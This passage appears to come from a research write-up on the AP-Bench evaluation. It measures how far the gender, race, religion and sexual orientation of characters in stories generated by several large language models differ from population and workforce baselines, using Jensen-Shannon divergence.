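*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that Jiang and colleagues used for retraining, here with logarithms to base 2. JSD is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. Because JSD compares each distribution with the average of the two, it stays finite even when a group in the target never appears in the model's output.

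If 90% of a model's CEOs are women and the comparison is with residents, *P* is (0.9, 0.1), *Q* is (0.498, 0.502) and *M* is (0.699, 0.301). The two divergences are 0.169 and 0.127, and JSD is their average, about 0.15. If the comparison is with actual chief executives, *Q* is (0.33, 0.67), the divergences are 0.300 and 0.239, and JSD is about 0.27. The same stories are nearly twice as far from the workforce as from the population. Comparing them with an even split also gives 0.15, so for gender the choice between residents and equal shares makes almost no difference.

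With open prompts, gender was the only attribute that the models stated often enough to score. The average JSD between the characters' gender and the population's sex ranged from 0.116 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.291 for GPT-5.6. If every combination of place, role and format were equally lopsided, one gender would make up about 87% of Gemini's characters in each, and over 99% of GPT-5.6's. Zheng and colleagues keep these scores out of their main results, partly because gender in a story and sex in a census aren't the same thing.

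They also compared the open stories set in the United States with both residents and job holders. Averaged over the six roles, all six models' stories were further from job holders than from residents, by 0.03 to 0.06. The difference for a typical role was larger, about 0.14 to 0.17, but the roles moved in opposite directions and partly cancelled out in the average. For example, if every nurse and engineer in the stories is a woman, the nurses are closer to the nursing workforce than to the population, while the engineers are much further from the engineering workforce.

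The prompt language could change these results. All the AP-Bench prompts were in English. In a preliminary trial with one DeepSeek model, 68% of the characters were women with English prompts and 43% with Chinese prompts for the same places and roles.

### Scores for elicited identities

The main AP-Bench scores cover race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. They come entirely from prompts that required the model to state these attributes, so they do not describe its defaults. Suitable population data existed for race in five places, religion in eleven and sexual orientation in six. The composite score is the average of the three attribute scores.

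| Model | Race or ethnicity | Religion | Orientation | Composite, residents | Composite, equal shares | Average change per combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.578 | 0.330 | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.493 | 0.355 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.264 | 0.933 | 0.599 | 0.558 | 0.330 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.380 | 0.231 | 0.913 | 0.508 | 0.462 | 0.279 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.564 | 0.244 | 0.854 | 0.554 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
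| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.511 | 0.336 | 0.821 | 0.556 | 0.487 | 0.311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.574 | 0.344 | 0.901 | 0.606 | 0.536 | 0.333 |

The composite scores range from 0.508 to 0.606 when the comparison is with residents. Chance can't explain them, since a model that matched the population exactly would score only about 0.03 with samples of this size. The software that labeled the characters made some errors, but the scores stayed between 0.42 and 0.63 even with a simulated error rate of 20%.

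Sexual orientation accounts for much of the composite scores, which would be between 0.31 and 0.46 without it. In the six places with data, 94% to 98% of people are straight, so orientation scores of 0.78 to 0.93 are possible only if the models rarely wrote straight characters. By a rough calculation, at most a fifth of GPT-5.6's characters and a twentieth of Claude Sonnet 5's could have been straight. In the love stories about a nurse, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote no same-sex couples without a cue.

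Markedness may explain the reversal. Writers seldom mention that a character is straight, so an instruction to state the character's orientation may suggest that it is worth mentioning. Whatever the cause, the composite does not show that these models fill their ordinary stories, which usually state no orientation, with gay and bisexual characters.

Using equal shares instead of residents as the comparison lowered the composites by only 0.04 to 0.07, but it changed the score of a typical combination of place, role and format by 0.279 to 0.355. The composites moved less because increases and decreases canceled out. If one combination goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and another from 0.5 to 0.2, their average stays the same, but a researcher would reach a different verdict on each. With cutoffs of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 for an acceptable score, 13% to 40% of the combinations, by weight, switched between acceptable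 and unacceptable.

The ranking of the models hardly changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was closest to both targets, and only Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max, at the bottom, traded places. The choice of target therefore matters much more for a claim like "this model underrepresents Muslims among Nigerian doctors" than for a comparison of models. Zheng and colleagues also scored the models against blends of the two targets. All six came closest to a blend with 60% to 70% of the weight on equal shares, so the identities they stated on demand fit neither standard well.
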